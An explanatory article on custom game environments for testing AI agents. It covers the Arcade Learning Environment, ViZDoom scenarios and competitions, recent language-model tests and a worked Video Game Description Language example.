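# Custom game environments for testing AI agents: ViZDoom, the Video Game Description Language and the General Video Game AI competitions

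## Why do researchers build their own games to test AI agents?

Custom game environments are video games that researchers write or modify to test artificial intelligence (AI) systems under conditions they control. Researchers decide what the system sees, what earns it points and which parts of the game are new to it. Two well-known tools for this are ViZDoom, a 3D platform based on the 1993 shooter Doom, and the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), a text format for simple two-dimensional games. In the General Video Game AI (GVGAI) competitions, programs play VGDL games that their developers have never seen.

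AI researchers have tested programs on existing games since Alan Turing worked out chess moves with pen and paper, and they have many to choose from. They make new ones because of the problems that arise when everyone knows the game in advance.

### The basic terms

In Freeway, a game for the Atari 2600 console, the player walks a chicken across a busy highway. A car that hits the chicken knocks it back and stuns it for a few seconds. The program that plays the game is the *agent*. The *environment* is everything the agent deals with: the observations it receives (a picture of the screen), the actions it can take (up, down, stand still), the rules for how cars move and collide, and the *reward*, a number that scores what has just happened. The agent gets one point per crossing. An *episode* is one play from the starting position to the end of the game. A *level* is one layout in which the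 rules apply, such as a particular arrangement of lanes and traffic.

In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) put dozens of Atari games behind a single interface. At each step, the software sends the agent a frame of 160 by 210 pixels, accepts one of 18 joystick actions and uses the change in score as the reward. That reward is only a stand-in for playing well. In Atari Tennis, an agent that did nothing scored higher than the learning agents, because a player who never really starts the match loses no points.

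Agents choose their moves in two main ways. A *planning agent* has a *forward model*, a simulator that lets it try actions on a copy of the game before making a move. In Freeway, it would copy the current state of the game, move the chicken forward in the copy, see a car hit it, then return to the starting state and try waiting. A *learning agent* has no simulator, so it plays many episodes and shifts towards the actions that led to reward. In Freeway, it learns about cars by being hit by them during play.

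Even with a perfect forward model, an agent cannot try every sequence of actions. With 18 actions and 60 frames a second, an exhaustive search one second ahead would take 18<sup>60</sup>, or about 10<sup>75</sup>, simulated steps. The better of the two planners that Bellemare and colleagues tested concentrates its simulations on the branches that look most promising. It scored 290,700 on the game Asterix, while the best learning agent scored 987. The planner took around 15 seconds per move, and the learner had only 5,000 practice episodes. Learning agents have improved enormously since 2012 and now beat human scores on all the standard Atari games, so the size of that gap is not very meaningful. But an agent with a forward model still faces a different task from an agent without one, so their scores do not belong in the same ranking.

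### Overfitting to a game

A method *overfits* to a game when it does well there but poorly across the wider range of games that the researcher cares about. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) credits this definition to work by Whiteson and colleagues in 2011. A program specialised for Freeway is fine if people only want it to play Freeway, but its score is misleading when someone presents it as evidence of general ability.

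Agents themselves can also overfit to a game. In the original Arcade Learning Environment, every game started from the same state and responded in the same way to the same actions, so a program could succeed by memorising a sequence of joystick moves. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) studied the Brute, a program designed to do this. It stores the histories it has played through, follows the best one so far and occasionally tries a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, it had outscored the best learning method at the time on 45 of 55 games.

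Machado and colleagues then added a 25 percent chance at every step that the game would repeat the agent's previous action instead of using its new one. Before this change, the Brute had looked like the better Asterix player. It scored 6,909 points, about twice the 3,501 scored by DQN, a learning agent that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. After the change, the Brute scored 308 and DQN scored 3,123.

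Engineers can also overfit an agent to a game through their design choices, and the standard example is the Simulated Car Racing Competition. Entrants wrote drivers for TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. The organisers' manual, *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013), describes a careful set-up in which each driver received only sensor readings chosen by the organisers, had 10 milliseconds to respond, and raced on tracks unknown to its author.

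The drivers got faster between 2008 and 2011. The slides for *The 2011 Simulated Car Racing Championship @ CIG-2011* (Loiacono, Cardamone and colleagues, 2011) include the winner of a 2008 contest, a neural network produced by an evolutionary algorithm, as a reference. On a track called Promontory it came last of ten, covering a distance of 8,450 in the time that the best 2011 driver covered 10,432. On the other two tracks the best driver beat it by about 20 and 18 percent.

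The slides also give the reasons. AUTOPIA, the overall champion, kept one number for every metre of track. Whenever the car left the road or took damage in the warm-up, AUTOPIA multiplied the numbers for the preceding 250 metres by 0.95 to record where it should be careful. Another driver, BFB3, used its vertical sensor to detect jumps and locked the steering straight until the car had landed. Mr. Racer, the winner on Promontory, did use an evolutionary algorithm, to set 13 variables. These are good ideas about driving, but none of them would help an agent play a different kind of game, such as one where a chicken has to cross a road.

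Togelius (2016), in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, describes the same pattern over a longer period. In the first years, the leading entries trained neural networks to keep the car on the track. Later, most of the best ones steered by hand-written rules and used machine learning only to memorise the track's shape. Togelius had an alternative to promote, having helped to design GVGAI, but the organisers' own slides support his account. They also show that hiding the tracks did not solve the problem. People engineered their entries for the car, the sensors and the physics, which stayed the same from year to year.

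The Arcade Learning Environment was meant to remedy this with a large collection of games. Bellemare and colleagues proposed that researchers tune their methods on a few training games and then test once on games they had not touched. They trained on five games and tested on fifty, which revealed that one of their methods did reasonably well on the training games but much worse on the rest. Five years later, Machado and colleagues found that researchers followed the rule inconsistently, and that some tuned their settings separately for each game. All 60 games in the standard suite were public, so the rule depended on researchers choosing to follow it.

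Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018) explain in *General Video Game AI* that GVGAI's founders decided to make game-specific engineering impossible. Entrants submit their agents before the organisers run them on unseen games, so someone has to make new games for each round.

### What a researcher can change

Researchers build their own games for secrecy and for control, and control matters more for many experiments. An Atari game is a closed program, which makes it awkward to alter, as Perez-Liebana notes in the opening chapter of a book on GVGAI. Someone who has the source code of a Freeway-like game can redraw the *map* with twelve lanes or change the *rules* so that cars brake for the chicken. They can give a *reward* for every lane reached, so that a learning agent gets feedback long before its first full crossing. The *observations* can be exact positions instead of pixels, or a view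 that hides half the road. They can also set the *time limit*, which determines which methods are feasible. For example, a planner that takes 15 seconds to decide is useless under the car racers' 10-millisecond limit.

Such changes do not always have the effects people expect. Bellemare and colleagues ran learning agents on the same Atari games but let them observe the console's entire 1,024-bit memory instead of the screen. Although the memory holds the true state of the game, these agents did no better than those that saw the screen.

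That comparison is meaningful because the games stayed the same while the observations changed. If a researcher added two lanes to Freeway and also cut the time limit, and the agent's score halved, the researcher could not tell whether the lanes, the time limit or both caused the drop. Making only one change would identify the cause. For the same reason, *OpenAI Gym* (2016), a widely used library of environments, gives an environment a new version number whenever anything in it changes, because scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

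Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, got around the sealed programs by overwriting the console's memory while a game runs. In their version of Freeway, the cars stand still. They deliberately made the game easier, because an agent's failure on a harder variant might only reflect the extra difficulty, and people might fail too. Across 15 games with one alteration each, people who had practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes improved on 13, while IMPALA, the most robust of the deep learning agents, lost more than half its performance on 10.

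In most experiments of this kind, one edit to a game can change several things for the agent. Parked cars, for example, alter the danger but also produce a sequence of images that the agent never saw in training, and researchers cannot separate the two effects from the score alone.

Researchers also use this method to test language models. *DiG-bench* (2026) is a set of 70 text-based games whose rules the player must discover. Google's Gemini won 18 of them, but it won 69 when the researchers added a concise description of the rules. Nearly all of the difficulty was therefore in discovering the rules rather than acting on them.

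### Three degrees of novelty

"Unseen" covers a good deal of ground, and results only make sense once it is clear how much was new.

The mildest case is **a new level of a known game**, such as Freeway with different traffic or the racing competition's hidden tracks. *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* (Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana, 2020) describes a GVGAI contest of this type, in which agents train on two levels of a game and then face three hidden levels of the same game. An agent engineered for that particular game may do very well, though one that has memorised a route will fail.

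The next step is **a new game in a known format**. The chicken now gathers eggs and avoids foxes, but it still moves on a grid, with the same buttons and the same kind of observation. The GVGAI planning contests test this. Entrants cannot prepare for the foxes, but they can prepare for grids, collisions between objects and the habits of the game designers.

**A new kind of game** changes the format as well. An agent that has only crossed roads has to bid in a card game or work out the goal from scratch. No program can be ready for every game, because it must at least be able to read the observations and send back a legal action. A kind of game is therefore new only relative to the ones before it.

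*GENSTRAT* (2026) ranked language models on 50 computer-generated betting games, then tested the ranking on games increasingly different from the originals. On ten new games from the same generator, the models' strength followed advance predictions with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. On ten card games without betting, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83. The order held up well in both cases, but these correlations don't measure how well the models played the card games.

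A new kind of game also becomes a known format once a benchmark publishes sample games. Language models learn from public text, so even the individual games may become familiar to them. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out that two of the models it tested came out after its 25 test games had become public, so their near-perfect scores are weak evidence of how well they would do on hidden games.

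### From VGDL to language models

Testing on unknown games is older than any of these tools. Stanford University's Logic Group ran a competition with unseen board-style games in 2005. For video games, the first software to run VGDL appeared in 2013, and the first GVGAI competition followed in 2014. *ViZDoom* (2016) added a three-dimensional world, and within months programs were fighting each other in Doom using the screen image alone. *ViZDoom Competitions* (Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski, 2018) describes these contests.

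The ARC Prize Foundation brought hidden games to the testing of language models in July 2025, when it previewed ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions. Three of the preview's six games were private, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). When the full set came out in March 2026, the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent on games that people could solve completely, according to the foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model had scored 62.7 percent on games kept from the public. By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100 percent with a special test set-up, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

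## What can be tested in custom Doom scenarios?

Michał Kempka and colleagues at Poznan University of Technology released ViZDoom in 2016, when the best learning agents had already overtaken people on average across the Atari games. Most Atari games show a flat world from the outside, but in Doom the player sees through the character's eyes, so a monster behind a wall or behind the player is not visible.

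### How the platform works

In *ViZDoom*, Kempka's team compared seven shooting games and chose Doom. Half-Life 2 gave no direct access to the screen image, Quake III Arena had no scripting language, and Doom 3 took up two gigabytes of disk space, compared with Doom's 40 megabytes. Doom also draws its picture on the computer's main processor, so a program can read the image without copying it from a graphics card, and the game runs on servers that have no display. However, its graphics are crude and its world is not fully three-dimensional.

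A *scenario* is a custom task built from a map, a script, rewards and ending conditions. The researcher draws the map in a visual editor that Doom's fans developed. The script determines what happens and when. For example, it can make a monster appear at a random spot. Rewards can come from killing a monster or picking up an object, and the episode can end when the agent dies, reaches a certain place or runs out of time. The researcher also chooses which buttons the agent may press.

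In *synchronous* mode, the game waits for the agent to choose an action and runs deterministically, so a researcher can reproduce an episode exactly. In *asynchronous* mode, the game runs at Doom's normal 35 frames per second, and an agent that takes a tenth of a second to choose an action misses about three frames. Both modes have a spectator version in which a person plays and the agent watches.

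The agent's main observation is the *screen buffer*, the pixels a human player would see. ViZDoom can add a *depth buffer*, which gives the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Wydmuch and colleagues describe later versions that can also supply a label for every visible object and a top-down map. Researchers can switch each of these extras on or off, so two agents can play the same game with different information.

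ViZDoom produces nearly 7,000 low-resolution frames per second on one processor core. That is 200 times the game's normal speed, so an hour of play takes 18 seconds. This speed matters because learning agents often need tens of millions of steps.

### A room with one monster

The simplest scenario in *ViZDoom* is a rectangular room. The agent starts at the middle of one long wall, and a monster that never moves appears somewhere along the opposite wall. The agent can step left, step right or shoot. One hit kills the monster, and the episode ends when the monster dies or after 300 frames. The agent gets 101 points for the kill and loses 5 for a missed shot and 1 for every action.

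If the monster is ten steps to the left, an agent that walks over and fires once takes 11 actions, so its *return*, the sum of its rewards, is 101 − 11 = 90. An agent that also misses five shots on the way takes 16 actions and loses 5 points for each miss, so its return is 101 − 16 − 25 = 60. A count of kills would rate the two agents equally.

These numbers also determine when a hasty shot is worthwhile. A miss loses the agent six points, including the point deducted for the action itself. If the agent needs *k* more steps to line up a certain hit, firing immediately is better on average only when the chance of hitting is above 6/(*k* + 6), which is two thirds at three steps away. If the researcher removed the penalty for missing, the threshold would fall to 1/(*k* + 1), or one quarter at the same distance, so the best agent would be much quicker to shoot even though the room and the monster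 were unchanged.

Kempka's team used this room to test how often an agent should make a decision. Their agents used deep Q-learning, the method behind DQN, and repeated their last action during skipped frames. The team trained each agent for 600,000 steps, then measured its average score over 10,000 episodes.

| Frames skipped in training | Score with the same skipping | Score with no skipping | Training episodes |
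|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 6,961 |
| 4 | 82.2 | 81.3 | 104,796 |
| 10 | 80.1 | 75.0 | 171,070 |
| 40 | 56.2 | 68.4 | 308,602 |

Skipping four frames worked best. The agent trained with four skipped frames scored almost as well when it had to decide on every frame, so its advantage must have come from training rather than from deciding less often during play. In training, the same number of learning steps covered 15 times as many episodes. The agent trained with 40 skipped frames did better once it could decide more often, which suggests that coarse control had limited its performance.

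The team's second scenario is a maze with an acid floor that steadily drains the agent's health. The agent has to collect medical kits and avoid vials of poison. It scores one point for each tick of the game's clock and loses 100 for dying. Surviving a full minute earns the maximum of 2,100 points, while an agent that stands still scores 284. After a million learning steps, which took 29 hours including tests, the agent averaged about 1,300. It sometimes got a perfect score, but from some starting positions it seemed to survive no longer than a random player.

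In training, the team also gave the agent 100 points for each medical kit and deducted 100 for each vial. These *shaping rewards* did not count towards the final score. They make the task learnable but also signal which objects matter, so the result does not show that the agent could have learned this from survival alone. In recordings, the agent walked towards the kits and backed out of dead ends. It also turned left and right on the spot, unable to settle on a direction, which the team thought was the most likely reason for its mediocre average.

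### Seeing the monster and knowing what to do

An agent that plays from pixels may fail because it does not recognise a monster, or because it recognises the monster and responds badly. The score is the same in both cases. One way to separate these causes is to change only how the game looks.

Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2016), in *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*, trained an agent to fight monsters in a maze while collecting health kits and ammunition. For each possible action, the agent predicts how its health, ammunition and number of kills will change up to 32 steps ahead. Its goal is a list of weights, such as 0.5 for ammunition, 0.5 for health and 1 for kills. The agent multiplies each predicted change by its weight, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total.

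This agent averaged 33.6 kills per episode in the maze where it trained, but 3.9 in versions of the same maze with unfamiliar wall and floor textures. The layout, monsters and rules were the same, so the drop came from perception. Dosovitskiy and Koltun then trained an agent on 90 differently textured versions of the maze and tested it on ten more. It averaged 22.6 kills with the new textures and 29.8 in the original maze.

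Moving to a new maze was harder. The agent trained in the first maze got 1.6 kills in a more complicated one, compared with 17.1 for an agent trained there. Training the first agent with varied textures raised its score only to 5.4. This comparison is less informative about the cause of the low scores, because the second maze has a different layout and is also harder to play.

Dosovitskiy and Koltun also changed the agent's goal within the same game. When they set the original agent's goal to kills alone, it killed 11.5 monsters instead of 33.6. It had learned to fight while maintaining its health and ammunition, and it played badly when those were no longer part of the goal. An agent trained with random goal weights between −1 and 1 got 24.6 kills when only kills counted.

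The prediction method beat A3C, a leading learning method of the time, by 33.5 kills to 5.6 in the first maze. However, A3C learned from a single combined reward, while the predicting agent learned from three separate measurements at six points in the future. When Dosovitskiy and Koltun limited their agent to predicting kills at one future point, its score in the textured mazes fell from 22.6 to 5.0. Much of the method's advantage therefore seems to come from richer feedback.

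*LevDoom* (Tomilin, Dai and colleagues, 2022) arranges changes of this kind into levels of difficulty. It has five levels for each of four scenarios, with more modifications at the higher levels. The modifications include new textures, obstacles, enemies of a different size or speed, and a change in the agent's eye height. According to the project's *Reinforcement Learning Module*, the researchers trained three popular learning methods on the two lowest levels and tested them on the other three. They report that some popular methods fail in the modified environments.

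The levels make it easy to see that an agent is fragile but harder to see why. In the Defend the Center scenario, the fourth of the five levels has mossy brick walls and flying enemies of a different size, according to the *LevDoom* repository. If an agent's score drops there, the bricks may have confused it, or it may be unable to hit a flying target. Faster enemies make the game harder even for an agent that sees everything perfectly.

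Another way to separate perception from decision-making is to give the agent some of the information it would otherwise have to extract from the image. If an agent plays much better when the engine labels every object, perception was probably limiting its performance. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation* (2025) is a ViZDoom case study of this approach that uses images marking which kind of object each pixel belongs to. Labels can also help when they are used only during training. Guillaume Lample and Devendra Singh Chaplot trained their agent, Arnold, using information from the engine about whether an enemy was in view, and this improved its play significantly.

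### Finding a distant reward

A learning agent that never reaches a reward has nothing to learn from. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues studied this problem in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), using a map of nine rooms joined by corridors. The agent's only reward is one point for finding a vest, and the episode ends after 2,100 steps.

The researchers varied the difficulty by changing where the agent starts. In the easy version, it starts at one of 17 places around the map and is sometimes close to the vest. In the "sparse" version, it always starts in a room 270 steps from the vest by the best route, and in the "very sparse" version it starts 350 steps away. An agent moving at random is very unlikely to reach the vest from either distance.

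Their solution was to pay the agent for reaching situations it cannot yet predict. One neural network looks at two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. To do this, it has to pick out the features of the image that the agent's actions affect. A second network predicts what those features will be after the next action. The agent's bonus is

*r* = (*η*/2) ‖*φ̂* − *φ*‖²

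where *φ̂* is the predicted list of features, *φ* is the actual list and *η* sets the size of the bonus. As the agent gets to know a room, its predictions improve and the bonus there shrinks, so it does better by moving on.

In the sparse version, the A3C agent never found the vest, but the same agent with the curiosity bonus learned to find it every time. In the very sparse version, the agent with the bonus reached a perfect score in two thirds of its runs, though each method was run only three times.

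Pathak and colleagues also tested whether the details of the bonus mattered. Agents that received random numbers as a bonus never reached the vest. The researchers then replaced 40 percent of the image with white noise. An agent whose bonus came from predicting raw pixels struggled because it could never learn to predict the noise. The agent that predicted only features related to its actions still got a perfect score.

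The two harder versions use the same map and reward and differ only in where the agent starts, which makes them a clean test of exploration. In the easy version, by contrast, the agent sees many rooms with different textures at the start of its episodes. Pathak's team suspected that this variety was why the pixel-predicting agent did relatively badly there.

Later researchers reused the set-up to compare other forms of curiosity. In experiments for *Flow-based Intrinsic Curiosity Module* (2019), two rival methods succeeded in the sparse version but failed in the very sparse one, and a third failed in both. The extra 80 steps of distance in the very sparse version revealed differences between methods that had looked equally good in the sparse one.

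### Remembering what is out of sight

An agent in a maze sees only what is in front of it, so some tasks require memory. The scenarios that came with ViZDoom were of little use for studying memory on unfamiliar maps, so Beeching, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget*, used a program to generate 256 mazes for training and 64 for testing. They had found that agents trained on only 16 or 64 mazes soon overfitted to them, and that increasing the number from 256 to 1,024 did not further improve performance on new mazes.

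In the Labyrinth scenario, the agent has to find an exit. In Find and Return, it has to find an object and then go back to where it started. The agents have a *recurrent* network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which the agents succeeded.

| Maze size | Labyrinth | Find and Return |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 99.5 | 95.1 |
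| 9 × 9 | 97.4 | 81.6 |
| 11 × 11 | 90.1 | 64.0 |
| 13 × 13 | 79.8 | 52.9 |

The scores in the second column are not enough to show that the agent remembered the way back, because it can also return by wandering until it happens upon the start. If the agent had a 79.8 percent chance of finding any one thing in the largest maze, it would succeed at two separate searches about 64 percent of the time. The actual figure of 52.9 percent is lower, perhaps because the agent has only 2,100 steps for both parts.

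In a third scenario, the agent must collect objects in a fixed order, and the episode ends if it touches the wrong one. All the mazes are 5 by 5. The agents' average score on new mazes, adjusted for the number of objects, was 0.86 with four objects and 0.08 with eight. Eight objects are harder to remember than four, but they also fill up a small maze and make the agent more likely to touch the wrong one.

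The best evidence that the agent remembered what it saw and acted on it came from the network's internal state, which Beeching and colleagues recorded during play in the fourth scenario. In this scenario, a red or green totem in the middle of the maze shows which colour of object the agent should collect. In one episode, the internal state changed abruptly at step 21, when the totem first came into view. Across 100 episodes, the states fell into three groups: searching for the totem, collecting red objects and collecting green objects. *DRLViz* (2019), a tool for inspecting the memory of such agents, later used the four-object version of the ordered task for a similar purpose.

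### Learning several tasks, and staying within limits

All the agents so far learned only one task. In *continual learning*, an agent learns one task after another and may lose its earlier skills. *COOM* (Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, 2023) tests this with sequences of Doom tasks. The tasks can conflict, since one requires the agent to seek out enemies and another rewards it for avoiding them.

The sequences contain 4, 8 or 16 tasks, and the longest go through the same eight tasks twice. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists three measures for them: average performance over all tasks, forgetting, and *forward transfer*, which is how much earlier learning helps with a new task. If an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time just after learning a task and 50 percent of the time at the end of the sequence, its forgetting is 30 percentage points. How much it forgets may depend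 on which tasks came next, so a forgetting score describes the agent on one particular order of tasks.

Doom scenarios can also test whether an agent respects a limit while it pursues a reward. In the room with one monster, a missed shot loses the agent 5 points and a kill earns it 101, so it can miss several times and still end with a positive score. That is acceptable if a miss only wastes ammunition, but not if it might hit a bystander. Research on *safe reinforcement learning* typically measures harm separately from reward and requires it to stay below a set limit, however much reward the agent earns.

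*HASARD* (2025) provides six ViZDoom environments for this purpose, each at three levels of difficulty. The agent has to judge danger from first-person images, so it is again hard to separate perception from decision-making. An agent that goes over the limit may have accepted the risk for the reward or may not have seen the hazard.

### The Visual Doom AI Competitions

The ViZDoom team held its contests between Doom-playing programs in 2016 and 2017. Wydmuch and colleagues write that entrants could train their agents with anything ViZDoom offered, including depth and object labels, but during matches, which ran in real time, agents received only the normal screen image. The score was the number of *frags*, meaning kills minus suicides.

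In the first of two tracks, entrants knew the map in advance and every agent carried a rocket launcher. In the second, the agents started with pistols and played on maps they had never seen, of which there were three in 2016 and five in 2017.

| Year and track | Winner | Frags | Runner-up | Frags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, known map | F1 | 559 | Arnold | 413 |
| 2016, unknown maps | IntelAct | 256 | Arnold | 164 |
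| 2017, known map | Marvin | 248 | Arnold2 | 245 |
| 2017, unknown maps | Arnold4 | 275 | YanShi | 273 |

F1 used A3C with a curriculum that started with weak opponents on a small map and moved on to harder ones. IntelAct was Dosovitskiy and Koltun's predicting agent, which had trained in mazes with many different textures. Its win on unknown maps fits their finding that varied textures in training help an agent cope with new surroundings.

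Arnold's results in 2016 owed a good deal to its developers programming it to crouch all the time. None of the agents could aim up or down, so many shots went over its head. On the unknown maps it died 5 times, while IntelAct died 83 times. The organisers disabled crouching the following year. They said they would have considered it an achievement if an agent had learned to crouch by itself, but Arnold's crouch was a single hard-coded key press.

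The 2017 margins were too small to establish a ranking. Arnold4 and YanShi each made 275 kills on the unknown maps, and YanShi lost because it killed itself twice. The rules had also changed since 2016, so totals from the two years are not comparable. The organisers entered the 2016 winners again to measure progress. F1 came fifth on the known map, and IntelAct came third on the unknown ones.

Much of the new entries' improvement came from human help. Marvin first learned from recordings of people playing, and it switched to a hand-written aiming routine when its network had low confidence. YanShi combined hand-written rules with two modules, one that learned from ViZDoom's object labels to detect enemies and items, and one that decided what to do. Frag counts don't measure how much each part contributed.

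Humans still seemed to play better than the agents, although the comparison rests on one organiser, who could consistently beat every 2017 entry by a considerable margin with some effort. The match records also point to specific weaknesses. Human players hardly ever fire unless they can see an enemy, but on the unknown maps an enemy was in view for only 76 percent of YanShi's attacks and 55 percent of Arnold4's. Certain textures made some agents shoot wildly at walls. The agents also tended to walk past each other and not give chase once an opponent was off screen. These results describe what learning agents could do in 2017, nine years ago.

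### Language models in Doom

More recently, Golchinfar, Vaziri and Marquardt (2026), in *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters*, compared four language models with a tiny network they had built. The test scenario was Defend the Center, a round arena where enemies approach from all sides. They converted each frame into a 40-by-25 grid of text characters representing brightness, and supplied a second grid for distance. Golchinfar produced the tiny network's training data by playing the same scenario for about two hours.

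The tiny network made 178 kills in ten episodes, while the language models made a combined 13 in 28 episodes. Google's Gemini Flash Lite made 8 of those 13, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini made none. The researchers conclude that small specialised models can decisively outperform general ones at real-time control, but only the tiny network had been trained on this exact task.

Golchinfar and colleagues partly blame the language models' slowness. The tiny network needed 31 milliseconds per decision, while the slowest language model took 13.3 seconds. However, Nemotron-120B survived for an average of 88 steps at 8.9 seconds per decision. If it made a new decision at each step, as the description of the experiment implies, that adds up to 13 minutes, yet an episode lasts at most one minute of game time. The game must then have waited for its answers, so slowness would not have hurt its performance.

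In a second test, all the agents made one decision every 20 ticks instead of every four. The gap narrowed sharply, with 10 kills for the tiny network and 5 for Gemini Flash Lite in ten episodes each. This was mostly because the tiny network played much worse after losing the advantage of the faster pace it had learned at. The result doesn't show that the language models could play well.

Several other differences could explain the result. The language models received each frame with no memory of earlier ones. They were given the frame as a picture made of text characters, although all four could have processed an image of the actual screen. None of them was among the leading models of 2026. Most importantly, the prompt listed the available actions but did not include an instruction to kill enemies or survive, whereas the tiny network had learned the aim of the game from Golchinfar's play.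 GPT-4o-mini mostly turned on the spot, which the researchers themselves attribute to the missing objective.

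## How is a game written in the Video Game Description Language?

To write a game in VGDL, a researcher uses one short text file to list the objects, what happens when they collide and how the game ends, and draws each level in a separate file. Researchers can write different games this way, whereas in ViZDoom they can move walls and change rewards, but the player always walks, turns and shoots in first person.

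### From a seminar to a game engine

VGDL came out of a 2012 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. In *General Video Game Playing*, Levine, Congdon and colleagues (2013) proposed a competition in which programs would play arcade-style games they had never seen. Organisers could show the agent pixels or a list of objects, reveal the whole game or only a first-person view, and provide or withhold a forward model. All eight combinations would require a supply of new games.

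A companion chapter, *Towards a Video Game Description Language* by Ebner, Levine and colleagues (2013), outlined a language for writing games. People had to be able to read a game's description, software had to be able to turn it directly into a playable game, and even randomly assembled descriptions should have a good chance of working. The group tested its ideas on Space Invaders, Lunar Lander and Frogger. For each game, it drew up a table of what happens when any two kinds of object collide, and these tables became the basis for VGDL's rules. Its prototype ran Space Invaders from a 26-line description.

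Tom Schaul, a member of the group, then published a formal grammar and a Python interpreter in *A Video Game Description Language for Model-based or Interactive Learning* (2013). He rewrote about a dozen classic games and standard learning tasks, and none took more than 40 lines. According to Perez-Liebana's chapter *VGDL and the GVGAI Framework*, the GVGAI team later moved the interpreter to Java because planning agents need a fast forward model. By July 2019, the collection had grown to 140 single-player and 60 two-player games with five levels each.

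### A complete game

The game below uses the Java engine's syntax. It resembles the Zelda-like example in Schaul's paper but has no monsters or sword. The player has to fetch a key and open a door within 20 ticks.

```
BasicGame
  SpriteSet
    floor > Immovable color=WHITE hidden=True
    wall > Immovable color=BLUE
    door > Immovable color=GREEN
    key > Immovable color=ORANGE
    avatar > MovingAvatar
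      nokey > color=RED
      haskey > color=ORANGE
  InteractionSet
    avatar wall > stepBack
    nokey door > stepBack
    key avatar > killSprite scoreChange=1
    nokey key > transformTo stype=haskey
    door haskey > killSprite scoreChange=1
  TerminationSet
    SpriteCounter stype=door limit=0 win=True
    SpriteCounter stype=avatar limit=0 win=False
    Timeout limit=20 win=False
  LevelMapping
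    . > floor
    w > wall
    d > floor door
    k > floor key
    A > floor nokey
```

The level is a corridor with the key at one end and the door at the other:

```
wwwwwww
wk.A.dw
wwwwwww
```

The *Sprite Set* lists the kinds of object in the game. The capitalised word after each arrow names a class whose behaviour is built into the engine. An `Immovable` sprite stays still, and a `MovingAvatar` goes up, down, left or right as the player chooses. Indentation groups sprites into families, so `nokey` and `haskey` are both avatars and move in the same way. *Sprites*, a page of the GVGAI documentation, explains that one rule about a family covers all its members.

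The Sprite Set also controls what the agent observes. The parameter `hidden=True` leaves the floor out of the agent's observations. Adding it to the key's line would make the agent have to find a key it could not see. A similar parameter, `invisible=True`, removes a sprite from the screen but leaves it in the list of objects that the agent receives.

Each line of the *Interaction Set* names two kinds of sprite and the effect of a collision between them. In this game, the effect always applies to the first sprite named. The line `door haskey > killSprite` therefore removes the door, while `haskey door > killSprite` would remove the player. The engine applies the lines in the order they appear, and they also award points.

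The *Termination Set* lists the ending conditions, which the engine also checks in order. The player wins when no doors are left and loses if the avatar disappears or time runs out.

Finally, the *Level Mapping* translates the characters in the level file into sprites. Each `k`, for example, puts a piece of floor and a key in the same cell. According to the GVG Framework's *Level Mapping* page, avatars must use capital letters and nothing else may. Schaul's example uses a capital G for the goal, which breaks this later rule.

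The fastest way to win takes six ticks:

| Tick | Move | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | The avatar enters the empty cell beside the key | 0 |
| 2 | Left | It reaches the key, which disappears, and `nokey` becomes `haskey` | 1 |
| 3–5 | Right | It walks back along the corridor to the cell beside the door | 1 |
| 6 | Right | It reaches the door, which disappears, and the player wins | 2 |

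A GVGAI agent receives each visible sprite's position, a number for its type and a broad category such as "static", but not the game's description or the names in it. The key and the door appear as two static objects with different numbers, and the agent has to find out what they do. If it tries the door first, it arrives on the second tick and the rule `nokey door > stepBack` pushes it back. It can still fetch the key and win on tick 9, three ticks later than if it had fetched the key first.

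### Changing one line or one character

Suppose the author changes the rule for reaching the door without a key:

```
    nokey door > killSprite
```

Now an agent that tries the door first loses on the second tick. The shortest solution is unchanged, but the game also tests whether the agent can avoid a fatal mistake. A planning agent can discover the danger by simulating the move, while a learning agent may have to lose a real game first.

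If the game's author deleted `scoreChange=1` from the key's line, the same six moves would still win, but the first point would come only when the door opened. An agent that picks one of the four directions at random has a 1 in 16 chance of getting the key in its first two moves and a 1 in 4,096 chance of opening the door in its first six. The edited game would therefore test whether an agent can find a distant reward, as the ViZDoom map with the vest does.

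Next, take the original rules and change one character of the level, replacing the empty cell beside the door with a second key:

```
wwwwwww
wk.Akdw
wwwwwww
```

An agent that heads straight for the door now picks up a key on the way and wins in two ticks. It finishes with 2 points, the same as the best play in the first level, even if it doesn't know that the door needs a key. A high win rate on this level would therefore not be evidence that an agent had learned the rule. If a wall had instead separated the avatar from the original key, no agent could have won, and the level would not have distinguished good agents from bad ones.

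### What VGDL expresses well and badly

VGDL works best for games that consist of objects moving and colliding. Its built-in classes and effects cover chasing, fleeing, shooting, bouncing, teleporting and turning one object into another.

Creating objects on a schedule is also easy. In Aliens, GVGAI's version of Space Invaders, one line defines a portal that releases an alien every 16 ticks until 20 have appeared. Another line gives each alien a 1 percent chance of dropping a bomb every third tick, or an average of one bomb per alien every 300 ticks. A single character in the level file selects either this slow portal (`1`) or a fast one (`2`) that releases an alien every 12 ticks.

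The first version lacked resources such as health and coins, as Schaul acknowledged. The Java engine added them, and agents can check what the avatar is carrying.

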